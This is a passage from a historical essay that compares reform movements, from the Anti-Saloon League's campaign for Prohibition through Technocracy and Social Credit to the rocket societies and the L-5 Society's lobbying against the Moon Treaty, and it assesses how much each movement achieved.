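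Wayne Wheeler heard Russell speak in 1893, became one of the League's first full-time employees and cycled from town to town recruiting churches while studying law. He described his political method to the journalist Lincoln Steffens as "the way the bosses do it, with minorities," according to Daniel Okrent's profile *Wayne B. Wheeler* (Smithsonian magazine, 2010).

In Ohio the League opposed 70 sitting legislators, nearly half the total, and all of them lost. Some would probably have lost anyway, so the defeat of Governor Myron Herrick in 1905 is better evidence of the League's influence. Herrick had won in 1903 by the largest plurality in the state's history, but had insisted on changes to the League's local-option bill before signing it. The League held more than 300 rallies against him. Just before the election Wheeler obtained a confidential letter in which the brewers' association asked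 its members to help Herrick, and sent thousands of copies to churches for that Sunday. Herrick lost, while every other Republican on the statewide ticket won. The Democratic candidate also supported temperance, which helped the League because church voters could switch parties without voting against their views on drink.

The method could fail where there were too few dry voters. Time reported on a congressional primary in St Paul, Minnesota, in which the League dropped a sitting member who no longer satisfied it and backed another candidate. A wet candidate, a 28-year-old bond salesman, won more votes than the two of them combined.

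### The amendment

Members of Congress had introduced a prohibition amendment in nearly every session since 1876, but none had got out of committee. In 1913 the League decided to try for one in earnest. Congress had just overridden President Taft's veto of a law against shipping alcohol into dry states, by 246 votes to 95 in the House, which suggested that two-thirds majorities were possible.

The other reason was the income tax. Until 1913, liquor taxes had provided as much as 40 per cent of federal revenue, and the League's executive committee considered the need for that money the chief argument against a national ban. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified that year, allowed Congress to tax incomes instead. The League had helped western populists campaign for it, but the income tax had much wider support, including repeated endorsements in major-party platforms, and would very likely have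 passed without the League.

In December 1914 the House voted 197 to 190 for a prohibition amendment, well short of the required two-thirds. The League put its money into the next elections, and at its peak spent more than $50 million (in 2010 dollars) in a single year. Wheeler recalled a decade later that the League's leaders knew on election night in 1916 that the new Congress would submit the amendment to the states.

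The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, five months after that election. The League could now argue that grain should feed soldiers and that the big brewers, with names like Pabst and Schlitz, were German enemies at home. The League had no control over the war's arrival, but exploited it with some skill. Wheeler secretly prompted a Senate investigation of the National German-American Alliance, a civic group that opposed prohibition, and the hearings in 1918 revealed that brewers had been funding the Alliance. By then Congress had approved the Eighteenth Amendment, by 65 to 20 in the Senate and 282 to 128 in the House. Nebraska became the thirty-sixth state to ratify it in January 1919, only 394 days after Congress sent it to the states.

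### How much was the League's doing?

Okrent writes that Prohibition "happened, to a large degree, because Wayne Wheeler made it happen." A reply, *Ghost of Wayne Wheeler* (2010), accepts that Wheeler was important but suggests that Okrent settled on him because the story needed a main character. But Okrent also writes that what really carried ratification through the states had nothing to do with political organising, and he points to the income tax, the women's suffrage movement and the war.

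Humanities considers prohibition unlikely without American entry into the war. Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* treats the war as only a boost to a cause that was already widely popular and had won its congressional majorities in 1916. The historian Kerr places prohibition within a broader movement to regulate business. For Ley and Clayton, perhaps the most important factor was that both major parties were divided, so neither could adopt the amendment or stop it. About 69 per cent of the voting members of each party in the House supported it. They argue that no other amendment since the founding period has passed without the support of at least one major party.

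These accounts are easier to reconcile given how narrowly the amendment passed Congress. In each chamber it had eight votes more than the two-thirds it needed, so nine members changing sides in either chamber would have defeated it. The League, the war and the income tax may each have swung that many votes, in which case each was decisive. The war probably mattered most in the states, because ratification required 36 and only 23 had some form of dry law after the 1916 elections.

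Divided parties and close elections don't fully explain the League's success, because both existed in the 1880s, when the Prohibition Party had its greatest leverage and got little more than some sentences in a platform. Comparing the two organisations isn't a clean test of party against pressure group, since the League worked in a later, more reform-minded period and inherited people from the party. John Woolley, the party's presidential candidate in 1900, told the League's 1911 convention that the "sparse and sorrowful prohibition militia" of former days had grown (Woolley 1911, *Prohibition*). Nobody knows how many of the League's voters first heard the argument from Prohibition Party candidates who had no chance of winning.

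The case for the League's early start is still strong. Wheeler believed the opportunity was closing because the 1920 census would shift seats to the growing cities and bring in "forty new wet Congressmen". If he was right, the amendment had to pass within about three years of America's entry into the war. A movement that began organising in April 1917 would have been too late to influence the election of the Congress that passed the amendment.

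### Repeal

National prohibition took effect in January 1920 and lasted less than 14 years. It achieved part of its purpose. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* cites findings that problem drinking, deaths from cirrhosis and arrests for drunkenness all fell in the early years. But many Americans found the loss of freedom intolerable, and the severity of the Volstead Act, the law that enforced the ban, surprised even some of its supporters. Illegal bars spread, and New York's police commissioner once estimated that the city had 32,000.

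The way the League had won made this worse. Odegard's *Pressure Politics*, written while the ban was in force, documented the religious sectarianism and intolerance of its campaign. Catholics and recent immigrants felt the law was aimed at them, and they lived in the cities, where most Americans now lived too. Wheeler's methods had also allowed the League to win over legislators without persuading a majority of the public. By 1932 most of the public clearly did not support Prohibition. It is hard to know whether a majority had supported it in 1919, because there were no reliable opinion polls, though voters in several states had chosen to go dry.

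The League was also weaker by then. The Rockefellers stopped contributing in 1923, partly because hostility to prohibition was hurting their other philanthropies, according to a report in Papers Past. Wheeler died in 1927. That December the League voted to replace his pressure on officials with publicity and education, as The Harvard Crimson's *Bacchus Deployed* (1927) reported. The next year it endorsed the Republican Herbert Hoover, and Time noted that it had never before openly chosen between presidential candidates. The League's strength had come from being able to reward either party, and the endorsement tied it to one a year before the stock market crash.

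Rich businessmen organised against prohibition. The leaders of the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment included the industrialist Pierre du Pont and John Raskob, who became chairman of the Democratic Party. The income tax had once let the League argue that the government could do without liquor taxes. When income-tax receipts collapsed in the Depression, opponents of prohibition could argue that the government needed liquor taxes again, and Franklin Roosevelt told voters in 1932 that legal beer alone would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. *Alcohol as cultural asset* attributes the end of prohibition to the economic crisis rather than the illegal trade. Opposition was growing before the crash, but resolutions in Congress to repeal or change the amendment rose from eight by 1925 to 102 in the 1931–1933 Congress.

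Thirteen states could still have blocked repeal, and rural areas had more than their share of seats in the state legislatures. The Association therefore campaigned for ratification by special state conventions, which no amendment had used before. William Clark, a federal judge, explained in a letter to a senator that voters would choose the delegates on this one question, and that the delegates would have no seats to defend afterwards, so a lobby would have nothing to threaten them with. Michigan's convention ratified repeal in April 1933, and Utah's completed ratification on 5 December.

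## Bellamy clubs, Futurists, Technocracy and Social Credit, 1888 to 1945

Four movements active between 1888 and 1945 wanted to reorganise society around machines whose full effects had yet to appear. The Anti-Saloon League, by contrast, wanted one law about a trade that voters could already see in their own towns. The American Nationalists, the Technocrats and the supporters of Social Credit all expected machines to produce plenty, and proposed ways of sharing it. The Italian Futurists admired machines more for their speed and power. Only Social Credit won control of a government. It ran the Canadian province of Alberta for 36 years without carrying out its original plan.

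### The Nationalist Clubs

In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), a rich Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find that the nation owns all industry. Every healthy citizen works in an "Industrial Army" until the age of 45, and everyone receives an equal share of what the country produces. Bellamy objected to capitalism largely because of its waste, which he blamed on failed ventures, rivalry between firms, periodic slumps and idle workers. He expected capitalism to end peacefully. Trusts were already absorbing their competitors, and he thought this would continue until the nation was the only employer. He called his programme Nationalism, meaning the nationalisation of industry.

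Bellamy's readers founded the first Nationalist Club in Boston in 1888. In *The Progress of Nationalism in the United States* (1892), Bellamy put the number of clubs formed in the next two years at about 150, and admitted that reporting had been lax. The historian Howard Quint, in *The Forging of American Socialism*, gives 158 clubs in 27 states in November 1890, 65 of them in California, and a peak of 165 the following February. Much larger figures also circulate. The Dispatch's *Bellamy's Children* repeats an estimate of 4,000 "Bellamy societies" in the United States.

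The lower count is easier to believe, because the movement's monthly magazine never had more than about 9,000 paying subscribers. The clubs also seem to have been small. Chicago's had about 50 members in May 1889, and New York's started with about 100. If those sizes were typical, 165 clubs would have had roughly 8,000 to 17,000 members.

The clubs had no national office and little contact with each other, and Bellamy was proud of this. He thought perhaps no reform movement had ever "got along with less management". Most members were middle class, partly because the Boston organisers had an unwritten rule that favoured men who had succeeded in business and kept out "the uneducated foreigner". Quint found that the clubs shared a clear purpose only on public ownership of local utilities.

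The Nationalists won their main victory on that issue. In 1889 those around Boston petitioned for a law allowing Massachusetts towns to build and run their own gas and electric plants. The bill passed the state House but failed in the Senate. The Nationalists returned with 13,000 signatures and the support of labour organisations, and in 1891 they won the law despite opposition from gas and electric companies with a combined capital of $35 million. According to Bellamy, 16 Massachusetts towns and cities had taken steps towards public lighting within a year, when fewer than a dozen nationwide had tried it before. British and European towns had run their own lighting for years, so legislators did not have to rely on a forecast.

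Although *Looking Backward* predicts a great Nationalist party, Bellamy opposed founding one. He feared that it would attract office-seekers and that a poor result would discredit the cause. Local groups in Rhode Island and California ran candidates anyway, with disastrous results. A Dutch Bellamy Party founded in 1945 lasted less than two years, despite the advantage of proportional representation. Later parties founded on a technology, such as the Transhumanists and the Pirates, accepted the risk that a poor result would discredit their cause.

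The People's Party, whose supporters were known as Populists, offered American Nationalists a quicker route to their goals. Farmers' organisations in the South and West had helped to create it in 1891. Edward Bellamy House's *Talking Politics* (2022) lists the parts of its 1892 platform that appealed to Nationalists: government ownership of railways and telegraphs, a graduated income tax, direct election of senators and an eight-hour day. Bellamy stood as a presidential elector for the party and published articles supporting it, though he did not want the clubs to become "campaign clubs". The party's presidential candidate, James Weaver, won 8.5 per cent of the vote, and nearly 1,500 other Populists won office.

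Some known Nationalists carried Bellamy's ideas into the Populist party. McHugh, in *Midwestern Populist Leadership and Edward Bellamy*, found that two active Nationalists, Jay Burrows and George Gibson, edited Nebraska's leading Populist newspaper for most of its life. The paper claimed 23,000 subscribers and once offered them the novel with a year's subscription at half the normal price. The Populist governor of Kansas, Lorenzo Lewelling, said, "I am a nationalist myself."

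It is harder to show that the clubs changed the Populists' demands, and McHugh does not claim that they did. Bellamy acknowledged that the Knights of Labor, a large workers' organisation, had already called for nationalised railways. Bellamy also suggested that a book of propaganda works only when it expresses what everybody was about to say. McHugh argues more modestly that the Populists had plenty of grievances but no picture of the society they wanted, and that the novel gave them one.

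The alliance drew hundreds of Nationalists out of the clubs and into the Populist party, which seemed to have a chance of winning soon. When the remaining leaders met in Chicago in August 1893, a Populist from Kansas urged them to keep their organisation independent, according to a summary by the Marxists Internet Archive, but little of it was left. Bellamy's weekly paper closed in February 1894, after costing him much of his small fortune. By 1896, when the Populists endorsed the Democratic candidate for president, only a few clubs remained.

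Two demands shared by the Nationalists and Populists, the income tax and the direct election of senators, entered the Constitution in 1913. Neither had much to do with Bellamy's forecast. His central proposal, national ownership of all industry, no longer had an organisation supporting it.

### Marinetti and Mussolini

The poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti launched Futurism before the First World War as an artistic movement that celebrated machines, speed and violence. In 1918 he founded the Futurist Political Party. Its programme included demands mostly unrelated to machines, such as equality between the sexes, land reform and the abolition of marriage, inheritance, military service and the secret police.

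In March 1919 Marinetti helped Benito Mussolini found the Fasci Italiani di Combattimento, the forerunner of the National Fascist Party, and the Futurists' party merged into the Fasci. At the Fasci's first congress that October, Marinetti called for the expulsion of the papacy from Italy. The Futurists and Fascists then fought the November election on a joint list with army veterans and won no seats.

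After that defeat Mussolini moved to the right, and Marinetti left the Fasci in 1920. They grew to nearly 188,000 members by May 1921 without Marinetti's programme. In 1929 Mussolini signed a treaty with the papacy recognising the Vatican as an independent state.

This is a fairly clear case of capture, although the Futurists joined willingly. The Fasci were not powerful enough to dictate terms. They claimed 40,385 members at the 1919 congress, but two years later revised that figure to about 17,000. The Futurists' mistake was to dissolve their own party into one that Mussolini led. When he dropped their demands, they had no separate organisation with which to bargain or carry on.

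### The rise of Technocracy

Technocracy was also the work of a forceful individual, Howard Scott, who appeared in New York's Greenwich Village in 1918 and presented himself as an engineer. Warren's *Technocracy Movement* credits William Henry Smyth, a Californian inventor, with coining the word "technocracy" in 1919. Many of the movement's ideas came from the economist Thorstein Veblen, who argued that financiers held back production to keep prices up and that engineers could run industry better without them.

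Around 1920 Scott, Veblen and others formed the Technical Alliance to measure waste in American industry. Its members included the economist Stuart Chase and Charles Steinmetz, General Electric's best-known engineer. According to *1930s Post-Scarcity Dreams* (Abbott, 2013), the Alliance prepared reports for a railway workers' union and for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. Scott wanted the Alliance to do research, while Veblen's followers wanted it to press for social change. In 1921 the followers asked Scott to resign, he refused, and the Alliance broke up.

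He got another chance during the Depression. In 1932 he formed the Committee on Technocracy with the industrial engineer Walter Rautenstrauch and the geologist M. King Hubbert, both from Columbia University. Columbia provided office space, and its president supported an "Energy Survey of North America", intended to chart how much energy and labour each industry used.

Scott based his forecast on the claim that machines let industry produce more goods with less labour, using more energy in total but less per unit of output. While production grew quickly, he argued, new industries could employ the workers machines displaced. Once growth slowed, mechanisation would destroy jobs faster than new industries created them, and people without wages could not buy what the machines produced. He thought American production had passed this turning point around 1915 and that the Depression was a result.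 He believed no government could solve the problem while it kept what he called the price system, because prices depend on scarcity and machines were ending scarcity.

His remedy was to replace money with energy certificates. Engineers would work out how much energy was available for producing goods and services in a year and issue each person certificates for an equal share. The price of each product would be the amount of energy used to make it. If there were 1,000 units of energy for 100 people, each would receive ten, and a coat that took a tenth of a unit to make would cost a tenth of a unit. Certificates would expire at the end of the year, so nobody could build up capital by saving them.

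American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* points out that energy is a poor measure of services, and that the certificates would in effect create another price system. Pricing by energy would also leave out demand, so two coats that took the same energy to make would cost the same even if everyone wanted one and nobody wanted the other. Ordinary prices would adjust to demand, but the engineers would need some other rule for deciding who got the popular coat.

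Scott promised that people would work four hours a day, four days a week, from the age of 25 to 45. Warren reports that each would receive the equivalent of $20,000 a year. American economic output in 1933 was less than $500 a head, so Scott was promising a fortyfold increase. Machines had clearly made the country more productive, but nothing in the energy survey could support a figure that large.

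### Scott's speech and the split

The press took up Technocracy in the winter of 1932–33, when about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. The New York Times alone ran more than 100 articles on it in three months, and publishers brought out about 20 books within a year. The writer Harold Loeb, one of Scott's allies, was good at supplying newspapers with material.

The attention also led reporters to investigate Scott's past. Stories had circulated that he had a degree from Berlin and had held important engineering posts abroad. His confirmed work included a job on a nitrates project at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, during the war and a small paint business in New Jersey. According to American Heritage, which draws on the historian William Akin, he seems to have had little formal education, and a government investigation had accused him of "gross waste, inefficiency, and shoddy workmanship"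 at Muscle Shoals.

On 13 January 1933 Scott tried to explain himself at the Hotel Pierre in New York, before 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists and a national radio audience. He rambled, predicted that things would get worse and offered almost no detail about what should happen next. Some followers later claimed that somebody had drugged him. Within days members of Congress were mocking the movement and Columbia was distancing itself from it. The American Engineering Council, which represented the engineers Scott wanted to put in charge, called Technocracy a pseudo-scientific hoax.

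Rautenstrauch left, and the movement split. Scott and Hubbert set up Technocracy Inc., while Loeb led a rival Continental Committee on Technocracy. In a 1934 bulletin quoted by Abbott, some of Loeb's members wrote that they still believed there was "a sound idea" behind what they called the fad and the fantastic figures.

Nobody knows how many people joined the Technocracy clubs. American Heritage writes that the clubs "may have numbered" as many as a quarter of a million members in early 1933. That is an upper estimate for a few excited weeks, and clubs that had sprung up all over the country in a single winter are unlikely to have kept reliable rolls. Scott's claim of half a million members in California alone in 1934 is not credible, since that would have been about one Californian in twelve. Crowds are a better guide to the number of committed supporters. In 1947, 600 cars took part in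 Technocracy's last big event, a motorcade from Los Angeles to Vancouver, and 5,000 people paid a dollar each to hear Scott speak.

### Technocracy in Canada and the ban

After 1933 Technocracy Inc. became a smaller and stricter organisation, strongest in the West. Members wore grey suits, painted their cars grey and saluted each other. *The Last Utopians* (Argyle, 2018) describes eight chapters in Vancouver and branches from British Columbia to Toronto. For many Canadians the organisation was also a social club. Vancouver had a Technocracy orchestra, and twelve men in grey formed the guard of honour at a Winnipeg wedding. These activities gave people a reason to stay while the forecast was not coming true, which is broadly consistent with Olson's theory.

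In June 1940, with the war in Europe going badly, the Canadian government banned Technocracy along with a dozen other organisations, including the Communist Party and the Jehovah's Witnesses. Prime Minister Mackenzie King told Parliament that one of Technocracy's aims was to overthrow the government by force. The police padlocked its premises and took its records and furniture. Joshua Haldeman, a Regina chiropractor and Elon Musk's grandfather, was tried for belonging to an illegal organisation and acquitted. Another member was fined $25 for a newspaper advertisement protesting against the ban, but won on appeal.

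Nobody produced evidence that Technocracy had advocated violence, and the government lifted the ban without explanation on 15 October 1943. Scott believed that his plan for "total conscription" of wealth, industry and people had provoked the ban. His delegates had presented the plan to a meeting of western municipalities on 1 June 1940, weeks before the ban. The timing fits his theory, but the ban also covered many groups unconnected to the plan. Argyle found that officials were still withholding some of the files more than 60 years later.

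### Why Technocracy did not last

President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal came too late to have ended the first wave of enthusiasm for Technocracy, although a common explanation is that it took away the movement's support by putting people back to work. Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933, seven weeks after the Hotel Pierre speech, and by then the press had already turned against Technocracy and Columbia had withdrawn. Technocracy Inc. also kept growing for part of the 1930s, while the New Deal was under way. The New Deal may still explain why no second wave of enthusiasm followed.

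Akin argues in *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977) that the Technocrats failed because they never had a workable theory of how to gain power. They rejected elections, parties and revolution, and expected the price system to collapse, forcing the public to turn to the engineers. In October 1939 Scott told 1,500 people in Winnipeg that collapse would come within four years, but by 1943 war production had ended mass unemployment. Ralph Rabb, a steelworker who became Scott's closest Canadian associate, told Argyle he had thought "something would happen" if the movement gave out information, "but few were interested."

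Akin's account fits the evidence better. In early 1933 the movement had press attention and possibly hundreds of thousands of sympathisers, but it gave them nothing to do except attend lectures. It had no bill before legislators and no candidates. Better credentials would have spared Scott some ridicule, but they would not have given the movement a bill or candidates. Warren suggests that the Technocrats probably helped create a climate in which the federal government could take a larger part in the economy. That is possible, though the Depression was pushing opinion in the same direction.

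### Social Credit wins Alberta

Social Credit made a similar promise to people suffering from the same Depression, and it did take office. Its founder, the English engineer C. H. Douglas, began publishing his theory in 1919. *Reckoning with the Machine* (Kuffert, 1999) explains its central idea, the A + B theorem. Douglas divided a firm's payments into A, which go to people, mainly as wages, and B, which cover overheads, bank charges and similar costs. The price of the firm's product has to cover A + B, but its workers have only A to spend.

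Suppose a bakery pays $60 in wages and $40 for flour and loan charges. Its bread must sell for at least $100, but its workers have received only $60. Douglas thought the same gap existed across the whole economy, so consumers could never buy everything that industry made. He wanted governments to fill the gap by creating new money and paying it to everyone as a regular dividend.

Critics usually object that the miller and the bank pay out the other $40 again as wages and profits, so total incomes can still equal total prices. Douglas's defenders can reply that the miller's workers may have spent their wages before the bread was on sale. But if production is continuous, the mill is paying new wages all the time. Spending can fall short when people or firms hold on to their money, as many did in the Depression, so the dividend might have helped then. But the theorem does not show a permanent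 gap, and without one a permanent dividend would tend to raise prices.

Douglas also made a moral argument that did not depend on the arithmetic. He regarded technical progress as a common inheritance that entitled everybody to a share of what machines produced. One of his Canadian followers, William Tutte, argued that if science was right to displace human labour, the displaced workers should not suffer financially and would have earned their leisure. Kuffert notes that unemployed people who wanted jobs were hard to persuade, and that property owners worried about who would own the goods.

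Like Scott, Douglas distrusted party politics. He thought voters could say what result they wanted, but that experts should decide how to achieve it. William Aberhart, a Baptist evangelist in Alberta with a large radio audience, ignored this advice. He used broadcasts, public meetings and study groups to spread a simplified version of the theory, in which the dividend became a promise of $25 a month.

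Dissatisfied with the governing United Farmers and the other parties, Aberhart entered the provincial election of August 1935 with a new party. It won 54 per cent of the vote and 56 of the 63 seats. The United Farmers lost all 36 of their seats. Aberhart's party was only months old, but its radio audience and study groups were already in place, and a rival who began recruiting that summer would have had nothing comparable. The Depression had also badly damaged the government he was running against.

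### The plan blocked, the party secure

The dividend was far beyond Alberta's means. Judging by the 1935 turnout figures, the province had about 370,000 registered voters, and paying each of them $25 a month would have cost roughly $110 million a year. In 1936 the province defaulted on some of its debt. It could pay the dividend only by creating money or credit, but Canada's constitution gave control of currency and banking to the federal government.

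By 1937 the party's own legislators had lost patience with Aberhart, and 22 of them rebelled. He kept his post by handing economic policy to a Social Credit Board, which brought in two of Douglas's lieutenants from Britain. At their urging, the legislature passed laws to regulate and tax the banks and to limit access to the courts. Another bill would have forced newspapers to print the government's corrections to their stories. The federal government used its power over provincial laws to cancel some of these measures, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that others were beyond the province's authority.

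Aberhart's movement had organised for years and won decisively, but at the provincial level, where the government could not legally do what the movement had promised. This obstacle was foreseeable, since the constitutional division of powers dated from 1867. A national Social Credit party, founded in October 1935, never came close to governing Canada.

Alberta's Social Credit party stayed in power after its defeat in the courts. It could blame Ottawa and the banks, and the war soon brought jobs. After Aberhart died in 1943, his successor, Ernest Manning, led a conservative government that favoured private enterprise, and the legislature closed the Social Credit Board in 1948. Oil discoveries from 1947 brought in money that the dividend was once supposed to provide. Manning remained premier until 1968, and the party governed until 1971.

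In neighbouring British Columbia, Douglas's followers formed their first study group in 1932 and spent most of the next 20 years in obscurity. They ran candidates in 1937 without success. Members worked for the movement in their spare time until they hired a full-time organiser. In 1952 Social Credit took over the provincial government, helped by a preferential ballot that the Liberals and Conservatives had introduced to keep out the socialists. The new premier, W. A. C. Bennett, was a former Conservative who had joined Social Credit the year before.

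Kuffert shows that the members had been moving towards Christianity, individualism and free enterprise well before Bennett arrived, which is evidence against capture. None of their branches had ever officially given up the dividend.

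## Spaceflight societies, 1927 to 1987

Social Credit needed a government that controlled the currency to carry out its plan, whereas the rocket enthusiasts of the same years needed money for engines and test stands. They wanted to travel to other planets, but their funding came from armies that wanted missiles. Almost 50 years later, a new generation led by the L-5 Society hoped to settle large numbers of people in space and sought support in Washington.

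### The rocket societies

German enthusiasts founded the Verein für Raumschiffahrt, or Society for Space Travel, in 1927, in the back of a Breslau alehouse according to The Forward's *The True Story of How Nazis Invented the Space Program*. They were inspired by a book by Hermann Oberth, who had set out the theory of spaceflight in 1923. The society soon had a journal and around 500 members, including an engineering student named Wernher von Braun. In May 1931 it fired a liquid-fuelled rocket to 2,000 feet, according to daviddarling.info's *Verein für Raumschiffahrt*. Science fiction writers and readers in New York started the American Interplanetary Society in 1930 and renamed it the American Rocket Society four years later because people were laughing at it.

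British enthusiasts had a harder time. Philip Cleator spent much of 1933 gathering six people for the founding meeting of the British Interplanetary Society. Its membership before the war peaked at a little over 100. The authorities held that the Explosives Act of 1875 forbade private rocket experiments, so members worked on designs instead, and in 1939 they published one for a ship to take three people to the Moon. The Air Ministry would not help, and an official replied that the ministry would not be justified in "spending any time or money" on jet propulsion (quoted in Michaud, 1986).

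### Bainbridge's military detour

The American sociologist William Bainbridge argued in *The Spaceflight Revolution* (1976) that spaceflight began because of a social movement, and that ordinary commercial, military and scientific motives do not explain it. Oberth and a few other theorists worked out the ideas separately, and small volunteer societies gathered around them. Von Braun in Germany and Sergei Korolev in the Soviet Union then led the movement on what Bainbridge called a "military detour". They persuaded their governments that rockets would make useful weapons, although their own aim was to leave the Earth. Governments eventually absorbed the movement into their space programmes.

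Some evidence supports Bainbridge's account of von Braun's motives. In March 1944 the Gestapo arrested him, apparently because he and some colleagues had got drunk at a party and said that Germany would probably lose the war and that the main task was to build a spaceship.

The German army may not have needed persuading. Walter Dornberger, the officer who ran its rocket programme, gave his account in a lecture published as *The German V-2* (1963). The army's ordnance department began studying rockets in the autumn of 1929, three years before it recruited von Braun. Dornberger thought that only a military sponsor would have spent hundreds of millions on an invention with no profit in sight, as had happened with aircraft. He also thought that any skilled group facing the same problems would have found the same solutions. Yet he said he had specified the V-2, the missile that Germany fired at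 London and Antwerp, himself. In 1936 his superior told him that more money depended on proving the rocket's military value. Dornberger, an old artilleryman, asked for a rocket that would carry 100 times as much explosive as a shell from the gun that had bombarded Paris in the First World War, and carry it twice as far.

Dornberger had an interest in making the army's part look large. He also said that without any one of a dozen people at Peenemünde, the army's research station, rocketry would have fallen decades behind, which is hard to square with his view that any competent team would have done the same. But the British case supports him on the importance of a sponsor. The British society had the ideas and no interested army, and it built nothing. (It was also smaller than the German society and started later, so the comparison is rough.)

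Bainbridge replied to his critics in NASA's *Looking Backward, Looking Forward* (2002) that historians who stress military needs are mostly describing later phases, and that the movement was crucial at the very beginning. The best evidence for his view is that the V-2 was a poor weapon. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), the historian Michael Neufeld calls it an extraordinarily expensive way to drop a one-ton bomb, and thinks Germany should have invested in conventional aircraft instead. Ballistic missiles became a serious threat only when they had nuclear warheads and much better guidance, so an army that looked only at costs and results might have waited to develop them.

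Neufeld estimates that the V-2 brought forward both the intercontinental missile and the space launcher by as much as a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union had rocket groups before German engineers arrived, and once they had nuclear warheads they would very likely have built large rockets with or without the societies. On this reading, the enthusiasts helped bring spaceflight about several years sooner and share the credit with the officers who paid them.

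The V-2 killed about 5,000 Allied civilians and soldiers. The programme's leaders and Albert Speer's armaments ministry decided to use concentration-camp prisoners to build it, and from 1943 prisoners assembled the missiles in tunnels near Nordhausen. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 prisoners' deaths to the V-2. Von Braun joined the Nazi party in 1937 and became an SS officer in 1940. Neufeld believes von Braun did both under pressure and considers his responsibility for the crimes debatable, but von Braun was directly part of the system that exploited the prisoners. The German society had closed during the 1930s, so its members had no organisation through which they could have objected.

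### The Moon race

After the war, von Braun and much of his team went to work for the US Army, and later for the civilian space agency NASA. By Michaud's account, President Kennedy's decision in May 1961 to send people to the Moon owed little to lobbying. The Soviet Union had just put the first man into orbit, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba had failed. But the enthusiasts had helped develop the rockets and had made the idea seem possible. Frank Winter, a historian of the early societies, thought their greatest contribution was to create a generation ready to accept spaceflight.

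The Society for the Advancement of Space Travel, an American group of the 1950s, had about 600 members at its height, including von Braun. The science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle recalled that it ceased to exist after Kennedy's decision to go to the Moon, because its members thought the job was done. The job was unfinished, because the Moon landings left nothing in orbit to build on. Enthusiasts had long agreed that a space station should come first, as a base for journeys further out, but NASA skipped that stage to beat the Soviets.

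### The founding of the L-5 Society

In September 1974 the physicist Gerard O'Neill published an article proposing large colonies in space. He soon added an economic case, arguing that the colonists would use material from the Moon to build solar power satellites, huge orbiting collectors that would beam energy to Earth. The first issue of the L-5 Society's newsletter listed his target dates: a construction site in 1982, a community of 10,000 people in 1988 and the first power in 1989.

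Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small technology firm in Tucson, Arizona, founded the L5 Society in August 1975. They named it after L5, a point on the Moon's orbit, equally far from the Moon and the Earth, where a colony could keep a stable position. They announced that they would disband the society at a mass meeting at L5. It had 126 members that November and about 3,000 in 1978. Michaud traces much of the early growth to science fiction readers, starting with a 1976 convention where Keith Henson spoke to an estimated 1,500 people.

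The prospect of going into space themselves attracted environmentalists and libertarians as well as engineers, along with people Keith Henson called "groupies". Some turned up at the office with all their possessions, and Carolyn Henson remembered telling one that she couldn't turn a pool table into a starship. O'Neill worried about bad publicity, and by 1976 he was distancing himself from the Hensons.

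### The Moon Treaty campaign

The L-5 Society's leaders learned of the draft Moon Treaty in the spring of 1978, more than a year before a United Nations committee sent it to the General Assembly. The draft described the Moon's resources as "the common heritage of mankind" and left the rules for mining them to a future international regime. L-5 members argued that nobody would invest without knowing the rules. An annoyed State Department aide told Time that it would still be possible to "make a buck off the moon" if there was money to be made there.

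In August 1979 Carolyn Henson telephoned Leigh Ratiner about the Moon Treaty. Ratiner, a Washington lawyer, was already lobbying against similar rules for seabed mining in the draft Law of the Sea treaty. He told her that about $100,000 would defeat the Moon Treaty. The L5 Society's board was divided. Pournelle reportedly thought the cause was lost, and an international lawyer on the board favoured the treaty, but in September the board voted to fight and hired Ratiner. By the end of November, according to L5 News' *Bulletin from the Moon Treaty Front* (1980), the campaign had cost close to $50,000. The society had raised only a third of that, in gifts ranging from a school student's $1 to a record $600.

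Ratiner briefed a group of young members, including Eric Drexler, who later became the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, and they went from office to office in Congress explaining the treaty to staff. Ratiner started with a friend, Representative John Breaux of Louisiana, who opposed parts of the Law of the Sea treaty and invited him to testify. After raising concern in the House, Ratiner went to the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and showed them that the opposition was "not just me plus 3,000 kooks". He also gave them a draft of a letter against signing. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, and its senior Republican, Jacob Javits, sent the letter to the State Department in November, and Breaux sent a similar one.

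The General Assembly approved the treaty anyway on 5 December, but President Carter ordered a task force to review the American position. In July 1980 the State Department's legal adviser told a Senate subcommittee there was no chance that the United States would sign before the following year. The United States still had not signed when Michaud's book appeared in 1986.

L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980) asserted that "L-5ers get all the credit" for the delay, but Ratiner's office supplied that report, so it is hardly independent. The hearings support Michaud's views that seabed mining mattered more and that the treaty was easy to defeat because few people outside a small circle of international lawyers supported it. A witness for the American Mining Congress, an industry body, argued against the treaty from the experience of ocean miners, and the head of NASA called his own attitude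 to it "massive indifference".

### Solar power satellites

A second campaign a few months later came close to testing Michaud's judgement. In January 1980 Carter's budget left out $5.5 million for further studies of solar power satellites, the economic basis of O'Neill's scheme. The society used Ratiner again, while Drexler and others again visited congressional staff. This time it also had a "phone tree", in which 500 to 700 volunteers each called others who would then call or write to Washington. Two committees agreed to authorise the studies, but the House subcommittee that controlled the money refused to fund them.

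The society was as well organised as it had been in the autumn, and probably better, but this time it had no ally as strong as the mining interests. It was also asking Congress to spend money, whereas the treaty campaign had asked the government only to withhold a signature. Two cases aren't enough to show which difference explains the defeat. Either way, the defeat makes it hard to believe that the society had beaten the treaty on its own.

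### The space PACs

Some members concluded that they needed to influence elections. In 1980 a group called Campaign for Space set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects donations and may give money to candidates. Michaud's *Organizing for Politics* (1986) reports that it gave about $2,000 to 12 candidates in 1982 and about $4,000 to 28 candidates in 1984, an average of about $143 each in 1984. American PACs gave $113 million in total in the 1983–84 election cycle, including more than $2 million from the estate agents' association.

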